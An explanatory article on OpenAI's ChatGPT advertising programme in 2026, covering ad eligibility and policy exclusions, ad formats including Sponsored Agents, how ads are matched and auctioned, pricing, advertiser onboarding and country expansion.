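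The other plans remain ad-free, but early in the test *ChatGPT Shows Ads* noted that OpenAI had left open the possibility of ads on more paid plans. OpenAI promises only that it will always offer some way to avoid ads, including ad-free paid plans and a free option with tighter limits. It could therefore put ads on Plus and still keep that promise, as long as other paid plans stayed ad-free.

To keep ads away from people under 18, OpenAI uses the age on the account and, where available, a model that predicts the user's age. The signals it uses include how old the account is, what times of day the person uses ChatGPT and what they generally talk about. Where age prediction isn't available, a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 could presumably see ads.

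The age rule also covers only accounts, and people can use ChatGPT without logging in. At launch, OpenAI did not show ads to logged-out users. OpenAI says in its current FAQ that ads in "logged-out experiences" are suitable for all audiences and that only eligible logged-in users get ads with mature content. Children who use ChatGPT without logging in may therefore see ads.

In February, TechInformed found that OpenAI's FAQ excluded ads from logged-out use, Temporary Chats, the period after generating an image, and Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Temporary Chats, which do not use or update ChatGPT's memory, still have no ads. The current FAQ does not mention Atlas, and OpenAI is now testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image.

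### The ad-free option on the Free plan

In late October 2026, free users could still turn off ads by accepting lower message limits. They had to open Settings and select "Ads controls", "Change plan to go ad-free", and then "Reduce message limits". Users looking for a way to turn off ads might not have recognized the last button, because its label mentioned only the message limits.

Users who make this choice may lose deep research as well as image generation. OpenAI's FAQ doesn't specify the lower message limit. When users reach it, ChatGPT may show a banner offering a paid plan or a "Show ads" button that gives them more access. They can switch back at any time.

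Free users can also turn off ads personalization, the setting that lets OpenAI use information from outside the current conversation. This changes which ads they see but does not remove ads.

### Conversations in which OpenAI does not place ads

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, bars ads from many kinds of conversations that could embarrass an advertiser. These include sexual content, graphic violence, hacking, fraud, weapons, gambling, political campaigning, disasters or wars, and explicit profanity if it is central to the conversation.

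The policy also rules out ads in conversations where the user is vulnerable. OpenAI does not place ads when someone discusses a sensitive health condition of their own or of a relative or close friend, or when a specific person is in serious mental distress. It also excludes conversations involving grief, loneliness, relationship trouble, unstable housing, urgent legal problems, serious financial hardship or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

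When deciding whether to show an ad, OpenAI looks at whether a subject is central to the conversation. The enchilada ad could still appear if the potluck host mentions in passing that a guest is recovering from surgery, but it should not appear if the host spends the conversation asking about their own cancer treatment. Describing a request as fiction or education does not automatically make it eligible for ads, so a user who asks for a graphic murder scene for a novel may not see any.

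These rules are narrower than those OpenAI described in February, when it ruled out ads near any "sensitive or regulated topics", such as health, mental health and politics. Read literally, that excluded every conversation about health. The current policy focuses on the health of particular people and on political persuasion. A general question about how much protein runners need or how the US Senate works doesn't clearly match any of its examples. OpenAI says the examples are not exhaustive, so it may still keep ads away from such questions, but it no longer promises to.

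### Health, financial and legal advertisers

OpenAI also accepts ads from regulated industries. In July it revised its rules on health and financial ads to specify which categories and markets qualify. With case-by-case approval, American advertisers can now promote products such as health insurance, dental services, credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. In August the policy still banned ads for legal advice, according to Search Engine Journal. By November 20 the policy allowed such ads from licensed professionals in the United States, including immigration and personal injury lawyers.

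The rules on which conversations can show ads still apply to these advertisers. A health insurer's ad could appear in a conversation comparing the benefits of two job offers, for example, but not in one about the user's diagnosis. The limits will be especially restrictive for lawyers, since many people who urgently need one are in the kind of trouble that makes a conversation ineligible for ads.

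Search Engine Journal pointed out in August that OpenAI had updated its February announcement three times without changing the sentence about sensitive and regulated topics. Anyone who relies on the announcement will get an outdated idea of the rules.

Many kinds of ads remain banned in all conversations, including ads for dating apps, alcohol, tobacco, cannabis, betting and political causes. Governments cannot advertise, even with public service announcements. Businesses cannot advertise an individual job or home, but they can promote a website that lists jobs or homes.

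OpenAI mostly uses automated systems to enforce its policies, and people review some of the harder or riskier cases. It acknowledges that "no review system is perfect". In October it said it was developing pilots with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, two companies that check where ads appear (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Integral Ad Science plans to test OpenAI's safeguards on a range of scenarios while keeping users' real conversations private. The tests could reveal weaknesses in the safeguards, but they would not directly measure how often ads appear in real conversations about subjects such as a user's depression.

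### New formats since launch

| Date in 2026 | Format | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Card with one image | Standard format |
| May | Ads made from a retailer's product feed | Beta |
| Early August | Carousel of products from one retailer | In testing |
| September 16 | Sponsored Agents | Test with selected US advertisers |
| October | Several images, shown while ChatGPT generates a picture | In testing |
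| October 26 | Card with four to six images | Open beta |

The standard card hardly changed in its first four months. In May, Digiday reported plans for optional buttons such as "shop now" and "book now", and for a shopping format with prices and customer reviews. About a month later, Digiday's *OpenAI looks beyond a single ad format* reported that the only change since then was a narrower card, 440 pixels wide instead of 480. Nate Elliott, an analyst at EMARKETER, complained that OpenAI was expanding worldwide with the only format it had tested, "without any idea if that actually works best".

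Retailers were the first to get something different, ads made from a product feed, which is a file listing a shop's products with details such as names, prices and pictures. If the boot shop from the earlier example sold 400 kinds of boots, it could upload one file and let OpenAI create the ads instead of writing 400 itself. The first feed campaigns ran in May, and Digiday's *OpenAI makes it easier to run shopping ads in ChatGPT* noted that their ads looked the same to users as any others. Search Engine Roundtable reported that OpenAI added a tool for uploading feeds to Ads Manager in June. Feed ads can now show star ratings, prices and sale prices, according to OpenAI's *Create Campaigns from Product Feeds*. Uploading a feed does not put a shop's products into ChatGPT's ordinary answers, though OpenAI says it may offer that later.

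Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Updates* (2026) reported that OpenAI told advertisers in early August that it was testing a carousel, a row of several products in one ad. Digiday's *OpenAI brings product carousels to ChatGPT ads* reported that all the products come from the same retailer and that OpenAI's system decides whether to show a carousel or a single product. Digiday expects that competing retailers could eventually appear side by side, as they do in Google's shopping results, but OpenAI has not announced this.

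In the test of ads in image generation, a user may see several images from one advertiser while ChatGPT creates a picture. The ad disappears when the picture is ready. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced the format on October 5, with mockups from the same grocer that appeared in the potluck example. Testing was to begin in the United States later that month.

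On October 26, OpenAI opened multi-image ads to Ads Manager users. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* calls for four to six square images that all link to the same page. The boot shop could use this format to show one pair of boots from several angles or on several trails, whereas a carousel would show different pairs.

### "More native" ads and Sponsored Agents

In its August 31 announcement, OpenAI said it would explore ways for businesses to interact with consumers "in more native ways in ChatGPT", but it did not explain the phrase. A native ad takes the form of the material around it, such as a sponsored article in a newspaper, so the natural equivalent in a chatbot is a sponsored conversation.

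OpenAI had been moving toward that for months. In April it was working with the ad technology company Smartly on ads that would open a chatbot conversation in a separate window, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT*. On September 16, just over two weeks after the "more native" remark, OpenAI introduced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*.

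Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, describes how a user who clicks an ad can start a labeled conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. Someone who clicks the boot shop's ad might tell the agent that they have wide feet and are planning a winter trip, ask about the boots, and then follow a link to the shop's website. This conversation takes place inside ChatGPT but is separate from the user's original one.

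OpenAI describes the agent's conversation as distinct from "ChatGPT's independent answers", so its promise of answer independence does not cover what the agent recommends. Users will need to notice whether they are talking to the agent or to ChatGPT. OpenAI's policies forbid ads that imitate ChatGPT closely enough for people to mistake them for part of the product. That rule will be harder to apply to a chat inside ChatGPT than to a card with a picture.

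Sponsored Agents are the only conversational ads that OpenAI is known to have shown users. Over the summer, Digiday found three job listings that mentioned video and interactive ads. OpenAI's ad policies also mention video, but its guide to creating standard ads only lets advertisers choose between one image and several. The guide has no special format for local businesses or mobile apps, so those advertisers would use the same cards as everyone else. OpenAI has also shown a mockup of an ad at the top of a conversation, but its current guides still place ads below the reply, except in the test during image generation.

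## How does ChatGPT choose an ad and set its price?

OpenAI's software interprets the conversation, looks for relevant ads, and holds an auction among those that pass its checks. The winner usually pays less than it bid. Advertisers can describe the conversations they want to appear in, but they can't select individual ones.

Most of what OpenAI has disclosed about how ChatGPT chooses and prices ads comes from its help pages for advertisers and an engineering post of October 21, 2026, "How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance". An ad stack is the set of programs that choose, price and deliver ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarizes how OpenAI's ad stack works.

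### From a conversation to a shortlist

Suppose a free user asks ChatGPT to plan a five-day walk in Scotland in November. A few messages later, they mention that they have wide feet and that their old boots leak. They haven't asked where to buy boots, but the boot shop from the earlier examples wants to show them an ad.

The ads system first turns the context of the conversation into search queries, such as "waterproof hiking boots wide fit", and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts about similar things have similar numbers. A simplified embedding could have just two numbers, the first for how much a text concerns the outdoors and the second for how much it concerns formal clothes. The conversation might get (0.8, 0.2), an ad for hiking boots (0.9, 0.1) and an ad for dress shoes (0.1, 0.9). The conversation is about 0.14 away from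 the boot ad and 0.99 away from the shoe ad, so the system would retrieve the boot ad.

Real embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and comparing a conversation with every ad would take too long. OpenAI uses approximate-neighbor indexes, which search only the most promising parts of the ad collection. They are much faster than a full search but sometimes miss the closest match.

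A language model that OpenAI further trained for this task also interprets the chat and nominates ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, calls it a custom "orchestrator" that infers what the user wants over several turns. In the example, the first message is about a trip, and the need for boots becomes clear only later. This may help explain why Similarweb found that about two-thirds of ads appear after the second prompt or later, though OpenAI could also be holding ads back at the start of a chat.

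The candidates then go through separate checks for eligibility, relevance and engagement, which in advertising usually means the chance that a user will click or otherwise respond. Other filters apply OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting, remove duplicates, and manage budgets. If the boot shop has $60 a day to spend and pays $3 a click, it can afford 20 clicks. Without pacing, which spreads spending over the day, the shop might use them all by mid-morning and miss people who plan their walks in the evening.

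OpenAI tells advertisers that it selects ads for "expected relevance and outcomes". It considers the conversation and the ad's headline, description and landing page. According to OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads*, it may also use information from the user's wider use of ChatGPT, depending on the country and the user's settings.

### Context hints and search keywords

Advertisers can also provide context hints, which describe the conversations, topics or keywords to which their products may be relevant. They attach these hints to an ad group, a set of ads within a campaign that share a maximum bid. The boot shop might write "people planning multi-day hikes in wet weather" or "wide hiking boots".

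On Google, the shop can target users' words more directly by bidding on the keyword "wide hiking boots" and limiting its ad to searches that mean the same thing. ChatGPT's context hints have no such setting. OpenAI says they guide the matching but are not exact-match keywords and don't guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation. The Scottish walker could therefore see the shop's ad without using any word in its hints, and someone who types "wide hiking boots" might not see it.

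The text of the ad therefore has to persuade the user and help OpenAI's system find the right conversation. OpenAI advises advertisers to be specific about what they offer, who it is for and when it would help. "Waterproof boots in extra-wide sizes" gives the system much more to match than "Step into adventure".

OpenAI may also change the ad itself. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) describes an automated process that can modify headlines, resize images, adjust the destination link or translate the text to make an ad more relevant. MediaPost expected this to unnerve some advertisers. A bank or insurer, for example, may have had lawyers approve the exact wording of its headline.

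Advertisers can't easily check how well the matching works. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that the system matches ads to queries it writes itself, which advertisers can't see. Google shows advertisers many of the searches that led to their ads, so they can exclude the useless ones. If ChatGPT keeps showing the boot shop's ad to people who want ski boots, the shop may have to guess the reason from its poor sales. But keeping prompts out of advertisers' reports helps protect users' privacy.

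Some advertisers can use a tool called Negative Phrases to keep their ads out of certain conversations. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* mentions it among the controls on where ads appear. OpenAI limits the tool to qualifying advertisers whose own brand policies create narrow requirements. It is meant for companies that must avoid a certain subject, and most small shops probably can't use it to better match their ads to conversations.

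### How relevant are the ads?

Outside evidence on the relevance of ChatGPT's ads is mixed. AI Beat, a technology blog, summarized an analysis of ChatGPT's network traffic in which a test account received travel ads while planning a trip to Beijing, ads for productivity tools while discussing project management, and sports betting ads while discussing the NBA. All of these ads fit the subject of the conversation. OpenAI's current policy bans betting ads, so either the rules were different at the time or those ads got past the checks.

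In August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that ads drew clicks at a reasonable rate, but some appeared beside unrelated topics, and the problems came after the click. A few well-matched examples can't establish how often ads are mismatched. The data suggests that a reasonable click-through rate doesn't prove the matching is good, since people may click out of curiosity or by accident.

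### Targeting by location and device

OpenAI's system takes a user's location into account. The company sells ads only in certain countries, which numbered 89 by October 22, according to EconoTimes.

It is less clear what advertisers themselves can choose. EconoTimes mentions a filter for targeting rules but doesn't list the options, and OpenAI's introductory guide for advertisers doesn't describe any settings for location or device. Ads appear in the mobile app and on desktop, but the guide doesn't explain whether an advertiser can buy only one.

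This matters most to local businesses. A boot shop with one store in Denver and no delivery would waste most of its ad budget on clicks from other states. Context hints are a poor substitute for a location setting, because a hint about Colorado could match someone in Ohio planning a vacation in Colorado.

### The auction

OpenAI chooses which shortlisted ad to show through a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". It has not published the exact formula, but the textbook version multiplies each advertiser's bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. Suppose two advertisers want the same place below a reply.

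| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| B | $3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

B wins despite its lower bid, because its ad is twice as relevant. It then pays only what it needs to match A's score, which is 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 per click. (A real auction might add a cent to break the tie.)

The second-price rule makes it easier to decide what to bid, because an advertiser does best by bidding what a click is worth to it. Suppose a click is worth $3 to B. If B bids $2.40 to save money, its score falls to 1.92 and it loses a click it could have bought for $2.50. If it bids $4, it still pays $2.50 against A, but it could beat a stronger rival and pay more than the $3 the click is worth.

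Weighting bids by relevance can also earn OpenAI more money. Suppose the relevance scores are predicted click-through rates, with 0.4% of users expected to click A's ad and 0.8% expected to click B's. If OpenAI ignored relevance, A would win with its $5 bid and pay B's $3 per click, so a thousand impressions would bring in $3 × 0.004 × 1,000 = $12. With the weighting, B wins and pays $2.50 per click. Users see an ad they are more likely to want, and OpenAI earns $2.50 × 0.008 × 1,000 = $20, two-thirds more.

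OpenAI may consider more than clicks when it chooses an ad. It says its system "aims to maximize both advertiser and user value", which could mean that it gives up some revenue to avoid annoying users. OpenAI hasn't published the formula, so nobody outside the company can tell how much weight users' interests get.

Advertisers also have to trust OpenAI's relevance estimate, because it affects the price. If OpenAI had scored B's relevance at 0.7 instead of 0.8, B would still have won, with a score of 2.1, but it would have paid 2.0 ÷ 0.7 = $2.86 per click, or 14% more. B would see the higher price but not the lower relevance score that caused it.

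A high enough bid can make up for poor relevance. An insurer with a relevance of 0.1 would beat B by bidding $25, because its score would be 2.5. OpenAI can prevent this by requiring a minimum relevance before the auction, which its separate relevance check may do. If only one ad passes the checks, there is no runner-up to set the price. Auctions often have a minimum price for such cases, but OpenAI's guide doesn't mention one.

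According to EconoTimes, an auction tool sets an ad's placement and price, while the language model only suggests candidates. But Osmundson describes the orchestrator as running auctions. Both accounts can be right if the model starts the auction and a separate program applies the rules.

OpenAI has also tested selling one placement to several advertisers at once. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*, citing an update sent to advertisers, reported that the test covered a small subset of ads and also used a second-price auction. In the usual extension of the textbook rule, each winner pays just enough to keep its position. If a third advertiser, C, had a score of 0.8, B would get the first place for $2.50 a click and A the second for $2 (0.8 ÷ 0.4). More places would give OpenAI more to sell, but they would also let advertisers who now lose the auction get clicks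 cheaply.

### How the ad reaches the screen

After the auction, the system checks the ad one last time and can drop it if it seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise, ChatGPT shows the ad below its reply. Another model writes a neutral introduction for each placement, according to EconoTimes, so some of the text around an ad doesn't come from the advertiser.

OpenAI runs ads on services, models and code separate from those that generate replies. If the ads system is slow or fails, the user still gets an answer on time, and OpenAI loses only the revenue from that ad.

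*Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system* is based on traffic that a researcher called Buchodi recorded from mobile users who had agreed to take part in research. ChatGPT's replies appear a few words at a time because OpenAI's server sends them in a stream of small pieces. Buchodi found that the server inserts ads into this stream while the reply is still being generated. Web pages commonly make a separate request for an ad, but the ChatGPT app doesn't.

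The shared stream is consistent with OpenAI's account, because two separate systems can produce the reply and the ad, and a server can then send both over one connection. The traffic shows only what leaves OpenAI's servers, so observers can't use it to confirm that the systems are separate or to learn how the auction worked.

OpenAI hosts the pictures in the ads on its own servers instead of the advertiser's, AI Beat noted, which lets it count impressions itself. Each ad carries four encrypted codes. OpenAI promises to charge only for valid clicks, and it can use one of the codes to check that a click is genuine. Others help connect a click with what the person later does on the advertiser's website.

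Outside companies can bring in bids, but they don't control this process. When OpenAI opened its ads to agencies and technology partners, its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) said that partners could help with budgets, bids and the ads themselves, while OpenAI's own system "controls all delivery decisions". The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* describes a similar arrangement with Magnite and PubMatic, whose software places ads across many websites.

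### Paying for views, clicks or likely buyers

Advertisers choose among three goals in Ads Manager.

| Goal | What the system looks for | What the advertiser pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Views | People to show the ad to | Impressions |
| Clicks | People likely to visit the website | Valid clicks |
| Conversions | People likely to buy, sign up or take another chosen action | Valid clicks, in the version called oCPC |

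Whether an advertiser pays by the impression or by the click determines who loses money when an ad performs badly. In the first boot shop example, 1% of users clicked, so $30 per thousand impressions worked out to $3 a click. If only 0.5% click, a shop paying by the impression still owes $30 per thousand impressions but gets half as many visitors, at $6 each. If the shop pays $3 a click instead, its cost per visitor stays the same and OpenAI's revenue falls to $15 per thousand impressions.

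When the shop pays by the click, it still risks paying for visitors who don't buy anything. Conversion-optimized bidding tries to reduce that risk by favoring likely buyers. OpenAI hasn't explained its calculation in detail, but such systems commonly multiply the value of a sale by the predicted chance of one. If the shop is willing to spend $60 on ads to sell a pair of boots, a click from someone with a 10% chance of buying is worth $6, and one from someone with a 1% chance is worth 60 cents.

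If the system predicts a 10% chance that a click will lead to a sale but the real chance is 5%, the shop could pay up to $6 a click and $120 per sale, twice what it wanted. Accurate predictions require data on past conversions, which advertisers have to send to OpenAI.

Campaigns with different goals may compete for the same ad slot. Ad auctions often compare their bids by converting each one into expected revenue per thousand impressions. For a click bid, this is the bid multiplied by the predicted click-through rate and by 1,000. A $3 click bid with a predicted click-through rate of 0.8% is therefore worth $24, and would beat a bid of $22 per thousand impressions. OpenAI hasn't said whether it uses exactly this method.

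### How prices have changed

In January, before the first ads appeared in ChatGPT, *Eric Seufert* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with the advertising analyst, put OpenAI's price at $60 per thousand impressions, with minimal targeting. The news aggregator Feedbagel described the planned price as triple the typical cost on Meta. Seufert compared the simple launch to Netflix's first ads. He expected OpenAI to gather conversion data and then build much better ways to measure and improve results.

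OpenAI added bidding by the click on May 5, explaining that a click can be a meaningful sign that an ad was relevant. In late May, The State of Brand, a marketing publication, cited an Adweek figure of about 0.91% for the click-through rate of ChatGPT ads, compared with roughly 6.4% for Google search. At 0.91%, an advertiser paying the old price of $60 per thousand impressions was spending about $6.59 per click. Paying the recommended $3 to $5 a click instead would have saved it between 24% and 54%.

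The next table shows what OpenAI would earn from a thousand impressions at these rates and at Similarweb's lower estimates.

| Click-through rate | At $3 a click | At $5 a click |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50% (Similarweb, June) | $15.00 | $25.00 |
| 0.68% (Similarweb, May) | $20.40 | $34.00 |
| 0.91% (Adweek, cited in May) | $27.30 | $45.50 |
| 6.4% (Google search benchmark) | $192.00 | $320.00 |

To earn $60 from a thousand impressions, OpenAI would need a click-through rate of 1.2% at $5 a click, or 2% at $3. None of the estimates of ChatGPT's click-through rate is that high, and in a second-price auction most winners pay less than their maximum bid.

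ChatGPT's click-through rate is lower than Google's partly because the products differ. Someone who searches Google expects to click on a link, and the ads often come first. A ChatGPT user has usually just read an answer by the time they reach the ad below it. OpenAI could raise its rate with better matching or more attractive ads, but it may never reach Google's level with the current placement.

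Prices seem to have fallen further since the spring. By mid-October, The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* had reported price cuts and a rush of new products for advertisers. When OpenAI runs an auction, it doesn't directly set the price of each click, but it can lower minimum prices, recommend smaller bids or offer discounts.

One reason for cheaper ads may be that OpenAI had more ad space than its existing advertisers were buying. The Information reported around the start of November that OpenAI had made deals with Magnite and PubMatic to fill the unused space. In a second-price auction, an advertiser with few rivals pays little, even if it bids high. More bidders would help OpenAI fill the unused space and raise the price of the space it already sells.

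## Who advertises, and how do they buy?

In February, a company had to commit at least $200,000 to advertise in ChatGPT. An American business can now start with a credit card and a budget of $25 a day. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. Retailers accounted for the largest share of American spending in both the spring and August, but financial companies grew from almost nothing to about an eighth of the total over that period.

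### Buying from OpenAI or through a partner

At first, OpenAI's sales team worked directly with a small group of advertisers. PPC Land puts the minimum commitment at $200,000 to $250,000. At the launch price of $60 per thousand impressions, $200,000 paid for about 3.3 million impressions. Sensor Tower spotted 30 advertisers in the first week and 117 in the week ending March 1, according to *More than 1,400 Brands Have Tested ChatGPT Ads Since Launch* in the newsletter aiadeconomy.

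OpenAI then brought in agencies, which plan and buy ads for their clients, and technology partners, whose software manages ads on many platforms at once. Criteo became the first technology partner on March 2, which gave about 17,000 of its clients a way to buy ChatGPT ads, PPC Land reported. OpenAI had just over 600 advertisers in late March, so most of those clients evidently didn't buy right away. By May 5, OpenAI was also working with four of the largest agency groups (Dentsu, Omnicom, Publicis and WPP) and with the technology companies Adobe, Kargo, Pacvue and StackAdapt.

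A partner saves an advertiser from learning another tool. If the boot shop already used Criteo to advertise on other websites, it could manage its ChatGPT ads through Criteo too. Partners also help screen advertisers. OpenAI's advertising terms require agencies and other intermediaries to check that each client legally exists, holds any licenses it needs and isn't under sanctions.

Many of OpenAI's more than 50 partners don't sell ads. Hightouch, Tealium and LiveRamp, for example, help advertisers send conversion data to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*. Advertisers can also buy ads through Magnite and PubMatic, which joined around the start of November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026) reported that advertisers can set spending limits, enter bids and upload ads on either platform.

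### Ads Manager

In April, OpenAI gave some of the pilot's advertisers an early version of Ads Manager, when the minimum commitment was still $50,000. PPC Land found that these advertisers could pay only by the impression. The options to pay by click or conversion were marked "coming soon".

On May 5 OpenAI began releasing a beta version of the tool in the United States and dropped the minimum commitment. Quartz (2026) reported that all American businesses could now use it, though OpenAI's post described a gradual opening. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* added that companies in restricted categories could not use it. Nine days later OpenAI added custom audiences, which let advertisers upload customers' email addresses or phone numbers and aim ads at those people.

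Months later, OpenAI's *Frequently asked questions* still calls the service a beta and warns that changes to the ads system can make an advertiser's spending fluctuate.

### A small firm's first campaign

Suppose the owner of the boot shop wants to try ChatGPT ads herself. According to OpenAI's *Ads Manager Account Setup*, she signs in with her ordinary ChatGPT account and enters her shop's web address. Ads Manager uses the website to draft an ad, which she can edit and turn into a campaign. She can also skip this step and write the ad later.

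She then enters the shop's name, country, currency and time zone. She can't change the last three later, so if she gets one wrong she needs a new account. OpenAI initially uses the name beside her ads and for billing. If the shop trades under a different name from its registered one, she should correct this in the settings before she starts, because changing the public name pauses her ads until OpenAI approves the new one.

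Next she adds a credit card. OpenAI's *Billing & Payment* explains that the company charges after the ads have run, each time unpaid spending reaches a threshold, and collects any remainder at the end of the month. In OpenAI's example, the threshold starts at $25 and rises as the advertiser pays its bills. The shop would pay $25, $50 and $100 twice each, or $350 in total, before its threshold reached $200. This limits how much OpenAI can lose if a new customer's card stops working. The shop's total spending still depends on its budget.

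The owner sets a daily budget of $60. According to OpenAI's *Daily budgets*, this is an average, so she could spend up to $120 on a busy day but no more than $420 from Sunday through Saturday. If she wants a fixed ceiling, she can set a total for the whole campaign instead. She can later switch from a total to a daily budget, but she can't switch back.

OpenAI's *Launch Campaigns* divides the rest of the work into three levels:

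- The campaign has a goal, a budget and a list of countries. She chooses clicks as her goal and the United States as her country.
- The ad group has a maximum bid and context hints. She bids $3 a click and enters the earlier hint about hikes in wet weather. If she also sold office shoes, she could give them a separate group with its own bid and hints.
- The ad is the card that users see. OpenAI recommends titles of 16 to 24 characters, so "Extra-wide hiking boots" just fits.

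The launch guide describes only country-level targeting. But in August, OpenAI listed "platform and geographic targeting" among its tools, which may help local shops avoid paying for clicks from people far away.

OpenAI reviews each ad before showing it and may also need to verify the business. An ad created during signup can start running as soon as it passes review, if the billing and campaign settings are in order, so a business owner who was only looking around could start spending money by accident. OpenAI displays a notice about this and generally won't refund someone who overlooked it. After a campaign is paused, its ads can keep appearing for up to 24 hours, and the business has to pay for them.

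Once the ads are running, the owner can see impressions, clicks and the click-through rate within about 15 minutes, but spending figures can take seven or eight hours. Until then, she can work out the most she might owe from her maximum bid. At $3 a click, 12 clicks cost at most $36. To see how many boots the ads have sold, she has to set up conversion tracking.

Some larger companies that work with OpenAI's sales team can pay by invoice and set a daily spending limit across all their campaigns, while the boot shop has to control each campaign's budget separately.

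### Minimum spending

| Period in 2026 | Minimum | Advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| February | $200,000 to $250,000 in total | First US advertisers |
| April | $50,000 in total | US pilot |
| From May 5 | No minimum commitment | US businesses using Ads Manager |
| Autumn | $25 daily budget | US businesses using Ads Manager |
| From the self-serve opening | 725-rupee daily budget | Indian businesses using Ads Manager |

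At $25 a day, the $200,000 that OpenAI once required would last almost 22 years.

exchange4media's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Ads in India* (2026) reports a minimum spend in India of 725 rupees a day, or roughly $8. A test at that level is cheap but may not be very useful. At OpenAI's recommended starting bids of $3 to $5 a click, the minimum would pay for one or two clicks a day. If 5% of visitors bought something, as in the first boot shop example, a shop getting two clicks a day would wait ten days on average for one sale.

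exchange4media's *ChatGPT Ads just hit $1bn run rate* (2026) cites a median price of 18 rupees a click for Google search ads, from a dataset of more than 100 Indian brands. At that price, the same budget would buy about 40 clicks. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since advertisers usually pay less than they bid. Several advertisers declined to comment because they had too little Indian data. Nikhil Khatri of the marketing company LS Digital expected brands to experiment before paying a premium.

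### What opened on August 31?

In July, businesses in only seven countries could use Ads Manager, according to OpenAI's *Ads Manager Availability*: the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. By September 2, OpenAI listed 52. Mexico and Brazil were among the additions, and the other 43 match the regions in the August 31 announcement:

- The 31 new European markets
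- India
- Algeria, Bahrain, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Morocco, Oman, Qatar and Tunisia

"The Middle East" therefore left out Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Israel, which are among the region's largest economies. CTech's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $1 billion* mentioned Israel's exclusion in its headline. By October 1, OpenAI had added all four, as well as Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam, bringing the total to 63.

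The business that advertises and pays must be based in a listed country to buy ads through Ads Manager. Companies elsewhere can create an account but can't buy ads until their country opens. Each campaign has its own list of target countries, so an advertiser and its audience can be in different countries. For example, a hotel in Egypt could advertise to people in Britain who are planning a vacation.

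For about the first week, European advertisers could buy ads only through OpenAI's sales team and its partners, which gave larger advertisers a head start. A small shop in Munich with no agency could sign up for an account but couldn't buy ads until self-serve access began.

In India, ads launched on August 27 with WPP and Omnicom as the first agency partners, and more than 50 brands were due to start that week. The self-serve tool for other advertisers probably opened a few days earlier than planned. OpenAI announced the opening for August 31 and listed India as available by September 2, but exchange4media's launch report gave September 4, and upGrowth, an Indian marketing agency, later used the same date in its setup guide.

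In its next large expansion, on October 21, OpenAI brought ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries. Advertisers there could use technology partners or Ads Manager from the beginning, with no head start for agencies this time, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. Fourteen are in Latin America, including Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Peru. The other countries include Nigeria, South Africa, Ukraine, Bangladesh and Pakistan.

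### From 600 advertisers to 100,000

| Date in 2026 | Advertisers | Source for the count |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | More than 600 | Reuters, citing an OpenAI spokesperson |
| Late August | 20,000 | The Information |
| October 7 | 60,000 | MediaPost |
| October 21 | More than 100,000 | OpenAI |

The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers "now use" ChatGPT ads. It also gives the figure of 20,000, which is more exact than OpenAI's own "tens of thousands". The March count comes from a Reuters report summarized in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*.

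That wording goes further than OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, over 100,000 advertisers "have run campaigns" since launch. A business that spent $25 in June and never advertised again would still count, so the number can only rise. OpenAI hasn't said how many advertisers are active in a typical month, which would be a better measure of whether they find the ads worth buying.

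Sign-ups accelerated in October. If the figures are comparable, OpenAI added about 1,100 advertisers a day from the end of August to October 7, then about 2,900 a day over the next two weeks. The 11 countries added in September may have contributed to the increase, as may businesses preparing for the holidays. The 26 new countries can't explain it, because they opened on the day OpenAI announced it had 100,000 advertisers.

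MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026) projected that the number of ChatGPT advertisers would pass 1 million in less than a year. At 40,000 more every two weeks, that would take about 315 days. But two weeks is a short period to base a year's forecast on, and the easiest advertisers to attract may have come first.

### How much do small businesses spend?

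OpenAI said small and medium-sized businesses account for "a material share" of its ads business, but it didn't define a small business or specify whether it meant a share of revenue, advertisers or campaigns. Small firms could easily make up 95% of advertisers but a much smaller share of revenue.

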